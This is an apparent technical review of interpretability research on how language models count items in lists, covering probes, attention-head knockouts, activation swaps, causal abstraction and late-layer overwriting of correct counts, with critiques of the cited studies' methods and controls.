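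The model's fixed depth would also limit a strict running counter. According to *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026), a number computed at one apple cannot reach the next apple until the following layer, so a chain across $L$ items needs at least $L-1$ layers. With 28 layers, Qwen2.5-7B could count at most 29 apples this way. A model that aggregates the items in parallel avoids this limit.

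Hasani and colleagues found something that resembles such a chain. They gave CountScope the vectors of a nine-item list only up to a certain layer and let the model compute the rest. The numbers from 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16, or eight steps in eleven layers. However, their plot scales each number to its own maximum, so a faint early signal for one number can look like a strong one for another. Garcia could read the count with linear probes from the first layer onwards, which suggests that the model has some measure of the list's length well before the chain would be complete.

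### Is it a count or a place in the list?

The number at the fifth apple might be a label for the fifth place rather than a quantity. It cannot just be the token's position in the text, because in the continued-counting experiment the third apple stays where it was yet carries a 7. But a label that goes up by one at each item would behave exactly like a count.

Lists with several kinds of item can distinguish a count of each kind from a label for position in the whole list. In one example, Hasani and colleagues used two apples, then three oranges, then four peaches. The last peach is ninth in the list, but CountScope reads it as 4. Across 500 such configurations, the count for the item's own type was much more probable than the overall count, which is strong evidence against a position label.

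However, the number matches an item's place in the latest group of its kind, not the total of that kind so far. When a list has two apples, three oranges and then four more apples, the final apple gives 4 rather than 6, because the start of a new group resets the number. If only a single different item interrupts the apples, the number continues to rise.

The difference between an apple's position and the count may not matter much for the partial counts, because the two numbers are always equal in a partition of identical apples. If the model represents the last apple of a partition as third in its group, it has the partial count it needs.

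Some evidence suggests that the number is fairly abstract. Hasani and colleagues also put a repeated word into short pieces of prose, such as a report with labels like "Keyword", "Repeat" and "Confirm" before the occurrences. Even without a comma-separated list, CountScope gave the right number a probability of at least 0.97 at each of the five occurrences in their plot. In another experiment, they averaged the vectors at each list position and took the differences between positions. Adding the difference between the sixth and third positions to the vector for a third apple, in layers 21 to 26, should make it behave like a sixth apple. For shifts of one to four places, the Causal Influence scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. Differences calculated from fruits also shifted the count for animals, and the model gave the intended answer 54 to 81% of the time.

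Dai and Fan's results are less uniform. When they shifted the readable count at every item from the middle layers onward, the answer moved in only three of their six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each intended change of one item. In sequences that mix a target item with distractors, they read the number of targets and the total length along nearly perpendicular directions, so the models represent the two separately. That result comes from probes, and the models still answered only 10 to 48% of these sequences correctly.

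### The restart at each bar

In the example with partitions of 5, 3 and 6, the last apple of the second partition should hold a 3 if the count restarts at the bar and an 8 if it doesn't. In the 2026 study, Hasani and colleagues applied CountScope to partitions of three to nine items and found each partition's own size at its end, so the count restarts after every bar.

The tokens that hold the count vary between partitions. In the first partition, the last item gives the count with high confidence. In later partitions, the last item becomes less reliable and the bar after it becomes more reliable. The last comma is reliable throughout, as expected from the earlier finding that the third comma in a partition of four already holds a 4. The final partition has no bar after it, so the model can get the 6 in the example only from the last apple, the last comma or tokens after the list.

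The prompt for this experiment mentioned the bars, but the model had to answer with only the total, not partial counts. Restarting the count doesn't help with that task unless the model can add the partitions internally, so the restart looks like an automatic response to the bar. One bar is apparently enough to trigger it, although a single odd fruit among the apples was not. Because CountScope detected the restart with a single-pass prompt, extending the finding to stepwise counting is an inference.

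The erasure experiments test stepwise counting directly. Hasani and colleagues let the model read the whole input, then set the vectors of a partition's last comma and last item to zero in every layer. The probability of the right partial count fell sharply for partitions of three to nine items. For example, the model became much less likely to write 4 for a four-item partition after they erased the vectors of its final comma and apple. Because they erased these vectors only after the model had read the list, the bar kept its original state, but any count it held did not make up for the loss.

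This would have been more convincing if the experiment had also erased an earlier comma and apple in the same partition, to check whether the end of the partition is special. It would also have helped to report what the model writes instead of 4. If it writes 3, it is probably using the count at the previous apple, but if it writes something arbitrary, the zeros may have disrupted more than the count.

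To find the layers involved, Hasani and colleagues ran the test in two ways. The deletion test checks whether a layer is necessary. They zeroed the last item and separator of each partition in that layer only and measured how much the log probability of the correct partial count changed. The insertion test checks whether a layer is sufficient. They zeroed the same tokens in all layers and restored one layer from the undisturbed run. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effects were concentrated in layer 22, which suggests that most of the information passes through that layer.

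The tests identify layer 22 as the layer where later tokens copy the count, but the network may compute it earlier. When the model is about to write "3" for the second partition, a head in layer 22 reads the last apple's vector at that layer. Zeroing that vector stops the head from reading it but leaves the apple's vectors in other layers intact. In the 2025 study, CountScope could already read every count up to nine by about layer 16, so the count is probably complete several layers before the heads in layer 22 copy it.

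## How do the partial counts reach the final total?

In Qwen2.5-7B, a partition's count seems to leave the list in layer 22. It must then reach the written step, and later the total. Only attention heads can carry it from one position to another, so Hasani and colleagues blocked heads one at a time to find the ones that do. They then swapped a partial count between two responses to see whether the total would change to match.

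### Blocking one head at a time

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Using about 1,200 sentences for each model, they blocked attention in all the heads in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five layers in GPT-J. When they stopped the last position from reading the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

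Hasani and colleagues used a narrower version, in which they blocked single heads only from reading the tokens they had identified in earlier analyses of the list and the written steps. Blocking head 13 of layer 22 lowered the probability of the correct partial counts most, while blocking head 1 of the same layer had the largest effect on the total. So the model can use different heads, even within one layer, to copy a count out of the list and to read the written counts.

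Head 13 of layer 22 also stood out in the attention records, but the knockout map is much sparser than the attention map. Several heads in layers 21 to 23 attend to the ends of partitions, yet blocking a single head usually makes little difference. Hasani and colleagues suggest that information travels along parallel routes, so other heads partly make up for a blocked one.

A simpler explanation is that many of the attending heads contribute little, much as Venkatesh's banana drew plenty of attention without changing the answer.

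The choice of measure could also make the map sparse. Suppose the right digit leads its only serious rival by 6 points before the softmax, which gives it a probability of 0.998. Blocking a head that supplies 2 of those points lowers the probability to 0.982, a change that would hardly show on a heat map. Blocking three such heads together lowers it to 0.5. All three heads matter and none compensates for another, but blocking only one has little effect on the probability because the digit's initial lead is so large.

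She could tell these explanations apart by blocking heads together and measuring logits as well as probabilities. If the other attending heads contribute little, the model should still write the right partial counts when she blocks them all and leaves only head 13. If the heads' effects add, the logit drops from blocking each head alone should sum to roughly the drop from blocking them together. If the heads compensate for one another, the joint drop should be larger than that sum. Layers 19 to 23 have only 140 heads, and blocking them all at once takes one run per prompt. Hasani and colleagues publish results only for single heads, so their explanation is reasonable but untested.

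In other tasks, removing many heads together has had large effects. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns of arbitrary tokens. They removed heads cumulatively, starting with the most influential, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the least influential heads of the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

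*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* is closer to counting because its task is to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B answered without written steps, removing 32 selected heads shifted its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. This result makes it more plausible that counting models spread such work over many heads, although removing heads as a group doesn't show how much any one head matters.

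The two maps from Hasani and colleagues are also not perfectly comparable, because the prompt for the attention records puts each partial count on its own line, while the knockout prompt puts the counts and the total on one line. The published attention map of individual heads covers only the partial counts, so there is no similar map to check head 1 against.

### Swapping a partial count

Blocking a head can show that the total depends on what the head reads, but not that a different number there would change the total in the right way. To test this, Hasani and colleagues let the model write its partial counts for two lists, then swapped one step's vectors between the two responses. They swapped the vectors in layers 18 to 24 at the colon, the space after it and the "partition number", then let the model write its totals. "Partition number" presumably means the written count rather than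 the 2 in "part 2", because they describe the swap as exchanging the steps' numerical contents.

In the paper's example, the model has counted the first list as 7, 4, 8 and the second as 5, 6, 3, so the totals should be 19 and 14. (The paper describes its lists as having four partitions, but the example has three.) The researchers then swap the vectors behind the second count in each response, while the text still shows a 4 in the first and a 6 in the second. The totals become 21 and 12, which are the sums of 7, 6, 8 and of 5, 4, 3.

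These numbers rule out several other ways in which the model could have reached its answer:

| How the model gets its total | First list after the swap | Second list after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the counts held at the written steps | 21 | 12 |
| Counts the apples again and ignores the steps | 19 | 14 |
| Keeps a running total from step to step | 19 | 14 |
| Reads an estimate of the whole total that each step also holds | 14 | 19 |

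The example rules out a running total especially well. After two steps the running total is 11 in both lists (7 + 4 and 5 + 6), so swapping it would change nothing. Hasani and colleagues also made the swap after the model had written all the steps, so a running total stored at the last step would have kept its old value. The model must have read from the second step when it computed the answer.

Changing the 4 to a 6 in the text might also have produced 21, but the swap helps locate the layers where the model reads the counts. Below layer 18, the vectors at the second step still came from the original response, so any head reading that step there would have read a 4. Since the total reflected the 6, the model seems to read the written counts mainly in layer 18 or later. This fits the attention records, which peak in layers 19 to 23, and the importance of head 1 in layer 22.

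### Count each part, then add

The comparison in the table is an informal use of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a complicated system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the theory with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third. To test this, an experimenter guesses where the network holds the intermediate sum, runs the network on 1, 2, 3, and replaces the state at that location with the state from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis and the guess are both right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

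For partitioned lists, the algorithm is "count each part, then add". Let $P_i$ be the $i$-th partition, $C_i$ its latent count, $W_i$ its written count and $T$ the total. The causal graph is

$$P_i\rightarrow C_i\rightarrow W_i\rightarrow T$$

and the calculation at each arrow is

$$C_i=|P_i|,\qquad W_i=C_i,\qquad T=\sum_i W_i$$

where $|P_i|$ is the number of items in the partition. The arrows missing from the graph matter too. There is none from the first partition to the count of the second, because the algorithm treats partitions independently. There is also none from the list straight to the total, so the list can affect the total only through the written counts.

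An alignment matches the algorithm's variables with parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a separate set of network states for each variable, together with a function that turns those states into the variable's value. Any other states play no part in the algorithm. In Hasani and colleagues' account, $C_i$ corresponds to the vectors at a partition's last item and last comma. $W_i$ corresponds to the vectors at the colon, the space and the written number in layers 18 to 24, and $T$ to the model's final answer.

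This makes $W_2$ a single digit in the algorithm but 75,264 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B (three tokens × seven layers × 3,584 numbers per vector). The swap exchanges all of them, including anything else that differs between the two responses, such as the name of the fruit. Geiger and colleagues define a narrower swap, the distributed interchange intervention, which would exchange only chosen directions within the vectors. If swapping a few directions gave 21 and 12, the experimenter could locate the number much more precisely.

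The usual score for such a test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines it as the share of matching interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. For $n$ pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{W\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

Here $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ when the states at location $L$ come from $s$, and $A_{W\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's answer when the variable $W$ takes its value from $s$. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. In the example, $b$ is the list counted as 7, 4, 8 and $s$ is the list counted as 5, 6, 3. The algorithm predicts 21, so the pair counts as a success only if the network writes 21. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024),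 the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the accuracy is 100%, and an approximate abstraction if it is lower.

Hasani and colleagues don't report this accuracy. They report log probabilities averaged over partitions, partition sizes and item types. These shift from the original totals towards the totals that the swapped counts imply, but we can't tell from these averages how many individual swaps produced the right total. They also don't explain how they scored totals that take two tokens in Qwen2.5, although 14 and 12 differ only in the second token.

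Any calculation of the accuracy would have to leave out swaps that change nothing. The partition sizes vary from 3 to 9. If all seven sizes are equally likely, one swap in seven exchanges two equal counts, so a network whose output didn't depend on its written steps would still score about 14%. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues handles this by focusing on "impactful" pairs, for which the algorithm predicts a different output after the intervention. It also uses only inputs that the network answers correctly. From 1,000 such examples it gets a million ordered pairs for each location tested.

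Swapping several steps at once would be a harder test, because a model that responds correctly to one changed count might still fail when two change. If the second and third counts both come from the other list, the first total should be 7 + 6 + 3 = 16.

The swap gives evidence about only one arrow in the graph. The table lists the evidence for the others and also covers the two missing arrows.

| Claim in the algorithm | Evidence from Hasani and colleagues | Missing test |
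|---|---|---|
| Each partition sets its latent count | CountScope reads the partition's size at its end | Swap latent counts during stepwise counting |
| The latent count sets the written count | Erasing the partition's end or blocking head 13 lowers the right number's probability | Check whether the model writes a swapped latent count |
| The written counts set the total | Blocking head 1 lowers the right total's probability, and a swap moves the total | Measure how often the prediction holds, also for several swaps |
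| The list doesn't affect the total directly | The final answer attends only weakly to the list | Block the route from the list to the total |
| Partitions don't affect one another | Counts restart at each bar | Change one partition and measure the others' counts |

The causal link from the latent count to the written count most needs to be tested by swapping vectors, because erasing them may disrupt more than the count. If the experimenter instead inserted the vectors from the end of a six-apple partition and the model wrote 6, she would know that those vectors determine which number it writes. The 2025 study already used a similar method for totals in single-pass counting.

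Good evidence from another task supports leaving out the arrow from the list to the total. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, the researchers kept the finished reasoning text fixed and set the vectors of the original records to zero. Exact-count accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-4-E4B. When they erased the vectors of the reasoning text instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) also describes models that, when counting letters, write intermediate counts and attend to them for the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B may well work the same way, but its mathematics-tuned relative did better on long partitioned lists without written steps, so a direct route from the list to the total is possible in a network of this size.

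These experiments don't show where the model adds the partial counts. Head 1 of layer 22 helps bring the written counts to the final position, but the model must still add 7, 4 and 8 to get 19. Stolfo and colleagues located the calculation for simple arithmetic questions in GPT-J's late MLP blocks. Hasani and colleagues report no interventions on MLP blocks, so their evidence for the sum in $T=\sum_i W_i$ comes from the model's answers rather than from an identified component.

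### A printed digit or a hidden count?

The vectors that Hasani and colleagues swapped include those at the written number. A vector at the token "6" starts out as the network's stored vector for "6" and probably still encodes the token's identity in layer 18. So the patch may have had the same effect as putting a 6 in the text. The total would then depend on the digits in the text, and the model would not need a separate hidden count at the written steps.

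Evidence from other tasks makes this plausible. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplications, then changed single numbers in the written steps. In one case they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as expected if it used the new digit. But when the model multiplied by 1, it often copied the other factor and ignored an altered carry. A counting model could take a similar shortcut and use information it already has about the list instead of an altered written count.

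Repeating the swap without the written number would be the easiest way to test whether the model uses the printed digit or a hidden count. The colon and the space come before the digit, so their vectors can hold the model's prediction of the 6 but not the printed 6. If swapping only the colon and the space still gave 21 and 12, the model would be using a count formed before the digit appears. If the total changed only when the swap included the written number, the printed digit would be the better explanation.

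A more thorough experiment would make the written partial counts differ from the actual numbers of apples. The experimenter can do this by writing the partial counts herself. In one version, the second partitions have four and six apples, but she writes 5 for both. In the other, both second partitions have five apples, but she writes 4 in one response and 6 in the other. The remaining counts are still 7 and 8 in the first list and 5 and 3 in the second. She then swaps the second steps.

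| Second partitions | Written second counts | Model adds | Totals before the swap | Totals after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 apples | 5 and 5 | Printed digits | 20 and 13 | 20 and 13 |
| 4 and 6 apples | 5 and 5 | Hidden counts | 19 and 14 | 21 and 12 |
| 5 and 5 apples | 4 and 6 | Printed digits | 19 and 14 | 21 and 12 |
| 5 and 5 apples | 4 and 6 | Hidden counts | 20 and 13 | 20 and 13 |

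Yang and colleagues used the same logic to separate a token from its role. In one pair of prompts, the same token appeared in different roles of a pattern. In the other pair, the pattern stayed the same while the tokens changed. Swaps between the first pair had their effect in early and middle layers, and swaps between the second pair had theirs in later layers. They could therefore tell which heads carried the abstract role and which carried the word. One weakness of the counting version is that a model may be in an unusual state when its response contains a 5 where it would have written 4. The experimenter should test both small mismatches, such as 4 against 5, and larger ones.

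Another way to remove the digit is to have the model list items without numbering them. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, the researchers copied the state at the end of a later item in such a list into the item before it. The model then skipped ahead to the matching record in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen3-8B and 21 of 30 with Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 0 and 2 trials when they patched in the item's own state. In nearly all the successful trials, the next item also continued from the new place. There was no printed number to copy, so something else must have carried the model's place in the list. But the researchers acknowledge that the copied states also contain the content of the record. The model may have continued from "the record about this city" rather than from "the sixth record", so content could confound this test as the digit could in numbered lists.

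For Qwen2.5-7B, the printed digit explains the swap more simply than a hidden count does. A hidden count would matter more earlier, between the apples and the written step, when the model has no digit to read yet.

### Sample sizes and controls

Hasani and colleagues don't report how many lists they used for the knockout map or the swap, or how much the results vary from list to list. Small samples are common in this kind of work, but other researchers usually report their size. Yang and colleagues, for example, used 20 prompts to find their heads and 20 different ones to test them.

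Testing on new prompts matters when an experimenter picks the largest of many effects. If none of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B had a real effect, noise alone would typically put the largest measured effect about three standard deviations above the average. Hasani and colleagues report no such test for either head. Head 13 is the safer finding because it has support that head 1 lacks, namely the highest attention to the ends of partitions. If head 13's large effect were only noise, its also ranking first in attention would be an odd coincidence, though one more likely than 1 in 784, because a head that hardly attends to those tokens cannot have much of a knockout effect.

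They also don't report random-head controls. This matters less for single knockouts, because the map includes all the other heads and so shows what blocking an ordinary head does. Controls are essential when experimenters remove heads in groups. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, removing the selected heads while the model reasoned raised the failure rate for the final count by 100 percentage points in both models. Removing random heads from the same layers also raised it, by 36.7 points in Qwen3-8B and 56.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Without that control, the researchers could have attributed the entire increase to the special role of the selected heads.

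The swap would need two controls. One would exchange steps that have equal counts but come from different lists, and the other would exchange tokens that hold no count, such as the word "part". Neither should change either total. If one did, part of the effect in the main experiment would have to come from the disruption caused by swapping and not from the counts.

Hasani and colleagues do not report separate interventions for lists that the model gets wrong, although their error analysis gives some reason to suspect that these lists may behave differently. Qwen2.5-7B got 51% of totals and 53% of partition counts right, and its total matched the sum of its written counts 86% of the time. If the 53% refers to whole lists with every count right, and addition was equally reliable whether or not the counts were right, about 46% of lists would have both correct counts and a correct total. Since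 51% of lists had a correct total, about 5% would have reached it from wrong counts.

Some of those could be errors that happen to cancel out, such as writing 4 instead of 5 and 4 instead of 3. Otherwise, either the model adds less reliably after it has miscounted, or it sometimes corrects the total with information from the list. Running the swap separately on miscounted lists would help to decide, because if the model adds its written counts, its total should reflect a swapped count just as closely when another count is wrong.

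## What if the count can be read off inside but the answer is wrong?

Qwen2.5-7B gets 53% of its partition counts right. When it writes 4 for a partition of five apples, it may have miscounted, or it may have represented the count as 5 internally and still written 4. Several studies from 2026 describe the second failure on simpler tasks, where a probe recovers the right count from the model's internal state but the model gives another number.

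A wrong answer has three possible causes. The count may be absent, so that the model is guessing. It may be present but unused, because no later component turns it into an answer. Or a late component may overwrite it with a different number before it reaches the output. The table shows how an experimenter could tell these apart.

| Diagnosis | Expected in recordings | Expected from interventions |
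|---|---|---|
| Absent | Probes fail once the length of the text no longer gives the count away | No change to a late component brings back right answers |
| Present but unused | Probes succeed, but the logit lens doesn't favour the right number at any layer | Changing the internal count leaves the answer as it was |
| Present and overwritten | The logit lens favours the right number at many list lengths until a late component reverses this | Replacing that component's output brings back right answers at many lengths |

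A model can also fall between these cases, for instance if it has a rough count but not an exact one.

### Ten apples and an answer of 8

Venkatesh asked five small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The models always chose their highest-scoring token, so repeating the prompt ten times gave identical answers, and each result rests on a single prompt.

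Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for every length between 8 and 15 that Venkatesh reports. Yet probes that read the count from the model's activations had an $R^2$ above 0.99, and around layers 8 to 11 their average error was 0.09 to 0.25 items. Rounding the probe's output would nearly always have given the right answer.

Venkatesh looked for the source of the 8 by applying the logit lens at three points in each late layer: before the attention heads, after them, and after the MLP block. In layer 14 of 16, the highest-scoring number was 12 at the first two points and 8 at the last. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP block overwrites a correctly encoded count.

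The lens readings don't quite show this. The block replaces 12, not 10, so on this evidence it replaces one wrong number with another. The reading before layer 14 was 12 at every length tested from 7 to 15, so it didn't follow the count. The right answer was among the five highest-scoring numbers in the last layers but never ranked first.

Interventions on the block give a more direct test. Venkatesh set its output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the corresponding block is in layer 26, Venkatesh replaced its output either with zero or with its average over lists of different words (mean ablation).

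| Apples in the list | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 zeroed | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, zeroing the block never corrects a wrong answer, and it makes the one right answer wrong. With ten apples, the model still outputs 8 without the block that seemed to write the 8, so something else in the network must also push the answer towards 8. With 12 or 15 apples, the answer changes to 16. This supports the claim that the block influences the answer on longer lists, but it doesn't show that the block was overriding a correct answer. It doesn't rule that out either, because zeroing the block may also disrupt the two layers that follow.

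The 3B result is better evidence for overwriting. The unchanged model answers 14 for every list in the table with ten or more apples. When the layer 26 block's output is replaced with an average, the model is right for 8, 9 and 11 apples and off by one for 10, 12 and 15. The average is the same vector for every list, so the rise in the answers from 8 to 14 has to come from the rest of the network. The rest of the network therefore holds a fairly accurate estimate of the count, but the layer 26 block normally prevents that estimate from determining the answer.

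But the block doesn't determine the answer by itself. With the original wording, it favours 14 over 10 by 1.75 points before the softmax. When Venkatesh rephrased the question as "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", the block still favoured 14 by 1.06 points, but the model correctly answered 10.

When commas, line breaks or bars separate the apples, the block in the 3B model pushes towards the right number by 2 to 4 points, and the model answers 10. The 1B model still answers 8. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2.5-1.5B. In its main results, commas restore the right answer, but in its appendix, no separator does. The lists in Hasani and colleagues' studies have commas, so Llama-3.2-3B's fixed answer of 14 might never arise on them.

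Venkatesh also replaced "apple" with other symbols in the prompt to the 1B model. Given ten copies of a symbol, the model answered 8 for five different words and letters, 9 for "7", and 10, the right answer, for "1" and "0". Venkatesh infers that the error is tied to repeated words. That may be so, but the test covers only one length, and a prompt full of ones or zeros might make "10" more likely for reasons unrelated to counting.

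### A count, or just a longer text?

Count and position rise together in the 13 prompts behind these probes, so the high $R^2$ doesn't show that the model has counted anything.

Venkatesh considers it important that the probes were more accurate on repeated words, where the 1B model fails, than on lists of different words, where it succeeds. The probes' average error on those lists was 0.29 to 0.52 items. However, the prompts with repeated words differ from one another only in length, while each longer list of different words also adds a new word. Length should therefore be easier to read from the repeated-word prompts, whether or not the model counts.

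The model could still answer correctly from length alone, because each word is one token here, so some useful information goes unused. But if that information is only length, the failure is less surprising. The network would have to represent length in some form to keep track of word order, and it may never have learned to use length to answer counting questions.

Ait Hou and colleagues have the same problem, since their main probes use common words of one token each, but they also checked the probes separately on wrong answers. In their seven models, the probe recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of those cases, while a probe trained on the model's own answers recovered the wrong answer in only 40 to 76%.

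That comparison makes the true count look more prominent in the network than the model's answer. But in Llama-3.1-70B, where a two-digit number is one token, the output layer produces the wrong answer from the same vector every time, and the probe found that answer in only 76% of cases, so the other 24% are failures of the probe. The probe's results are also harder to interpret for Qwen2.5, because it reads the state just before the first digit. If the model writes 12 for a list of 11, the first digit is correct and the mistake comes one token later, where Qwen2.5-32B gave "2" a probability of 0.885 and "1" only 0.111. The probe doesn't show that the true count was still available at that later token.

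Garcia has the best control. The prompts are paragraphs that mention an animal 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 times, combined with three levels of distracting animals, four text lengths and three spacings, for 216 combinations with 20 prompts each. Every count appears at every text length, so a probe can't get the count from length alone. The high $R^2$ values in Qwen3-8B are therefore much stronger evidence of a count.

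### Counts at right angles to the digits

Garcia proposes a geometric reason why such a count might go unused. The output layer holds a vector $w_t$ for every token $t$ and computes the token's score from the final state $h$ as $w_t\cdot h$. If the state moves a distance $\delta$ in some direction, and $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and $w_t$, the score changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}(t)=\delta\,\lVert w_t\rVert\cos\theta$$

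In Qwen3-8B, the digit vectors have an average length of about 1.46, so a step of length 1 along one of them raises that digit's score by about 1.46 on average. A step at right angles to the vector doesn't change that digit's score.

Garcia compared the direction the probe uses to read the count with the output vectors for numbers. The absolute cosine was at most 0.032 at any layer and averaged 0.016, barely above the 0.013 for random directions. A step of length 1 along the count direction would therefore change a digit's score by less than 0.05. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115, so information that reaches the output can be much better aligned with the output vectors.

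The geometry can't be the whole explanation, though. On more natural prompts, such as a short scene with several dogs, the cosine was just as small, at 0.015, but the model got 88.7% right when it could write up to 15 tokens in its chat format. It can evidently answer correctly within a few tokens even when the probe's direction is nearly at right angles to all the digit vectors. The cosine also depends somewhat on how the direction is chosen: using the difference between average states for different counts, Garcia got 0.038, about three times the random value.

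To test the diagnosis, Garcia retrained only the output vectors for the digits 1 to 9 (36,864 numbers). When the model had to choose among these digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%, where guessing would give 11%. Retraining vectors for other tokens had no such effect. But when the retrained model could write freely, its accuracy was 0%. Garcia explains in a plain-language account that the model begins with reasoning such as "Let's see, I need to count the cats", and the retraining affects only the digits.

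This repair is a weaker causal test than it appears. The nine trained vectors assign a state to one of nine counts, so they are a linear classifier, another probe, in place of the usual output layer. The repair's success shows that the count is still readable from the final state, which is evidence against any late component having erased it. But it doesn't show that the original model failed because its digit vectors pointed the wrong way, since a new classifier would help whatever the cause.

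The low starting accuracy also needs careful interpretation. On all 600 test prompts, the unmodified model's highest-scoring token was not a digit. The forced choice therefore compares digits when the model is about to write something else, so its ranking of the digits may mean little. Garcia reports that the same model's accuracy when writing freely ranges from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt and the number of tokens allowed. With its chat format, the model produced a correct digit as its first token 22% of the time but reached 91% when it could finish its answer, so some of the failures come from when the experimenter checks the answer.

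A more extensive repair does work when the model writes freely. LoRA retrains a model with little compute by adding small trainable matrices to its existing weights. Garcia applied it to the matrices that produce each attention head's queries and values, and the retrained model scored 83.1% on a mixture of counting and addition tasks. After retraining, the output layer typically ranked the right digit first. Garcia concludes that the attention heads had failed to carry the count to the output in a usable form.

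But in a comparison on counting alone, the same kind of retraining gave 63.5% for queries and values and 96.0% for the MLP blocks. Garcia acknowledges that this was the opposite of what was expected. Garcia's explanation is that retraining the MLP blocks helps by adding general capacity, and only retraining attention repairs the route. That is possible, but either kind of retraining could also have taught the model a new way to count, so we can't tell from either result where the fault was in the original network.

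### Letters in a word

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes the clearest claim of active suppression. It tests models on counting letters, with prompts such as "The number of 'a's in apple is". The correct answers to its 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, and the models were right only about a third of the time, no better than chance. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

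Probes did much better on words that were not in their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were over 90% accurate on single tokens in the early layers and over 80% at the last token of the word. Longer words tend to contain more copies of a letter, so word length may have helped the probes, though probably not enough to explain these results. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, accuracy stayed below 80%, so part of the count is already missing before any late component could suppress it.

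*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to track the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right one. It treats a widening gap as suppression of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP block in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9 and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block accounted for nearly all of the widening, at 7.5 points.

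A gap like this can also widen without suppression. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 0.010 and the correct "2" a probability of 0.008, because most of the probability is still on tokens that aren't numbers. If a late block adds 5 to both logits, the probabilities become 0.41 and 0.32. The gap has grown by 8 percentage points, although the right answer is now about forty times as likely and the ratio between the two probabilities hasn't changed. The researchers also selected prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so the gap had to be positive by the end.

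The activation patching could have settled this. The researchers made pairs of prompts by changing the word ("apple" to "ada"), the letter ("a" to "p") or both, and each change alters the correct count. They patched the activations of whole layers, MLP blocks and single heads from the original prompt into the altered one at every token position, and scored each patch by its normalised recovery.

Restoring a layer's attention typically brought back less than 5%, and these small effects were scattered over many layers, so no single place seems to carry the letter count to the answer. One head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10 to 15%, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* presents as support for late suppression. The paper places this head in the last layer but labels it layer 32, although Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers.

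The averaging also gives extra weight to large scores. If one prompt had a score of −0.5 and nine had scores of 0, the ordinary average would be −0.05, but this method would give −0.5. A few prompts could therefore account for much of the head's effect.

The patching used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the original prompt, whereas the logit lens was applied to prompts that the model got wrong. A head that works against the right answer in the first set does not necessarily cause the errors in the second. Testing this would require replacing the output of the last MLP block on the failing prompts and checking whether the right count comes back.

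### Removing the late block, or strengthening the count

Ait Hou and colleagues ran a similar test on lists of different words. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Its accuracy rose to 75% at twelve words and fell to 25% at thirteen. The logit lens showed the right digit gaining probability in the middle layers and losing it later, as expected if a late component overwrites the count.

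They then multiplied the output of one late MLP block by −0.5, which reversed and halved its contribution. Doing this at the best layer corrected six of the eight failures they selected. They also tested all the failures on lists of 11, 13 and 15 words, using one half to choose the layer and the other half to test it. The success rate was 20% for Qwen2.5-32B and 25% for Qwen2.5-14B. It was 5.5% for Gemma-2-27B, which also tends to answer odd lengths with even numbers.

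Across list lengths in Qwen, the same change corrected 84 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong. If the block mainly overwrote correct counts, reversing it should have helped more often than it harmed. It seems more likely that the block helps the model choose among numbers in general, and that disturbing it shifts the errors to other lengths.

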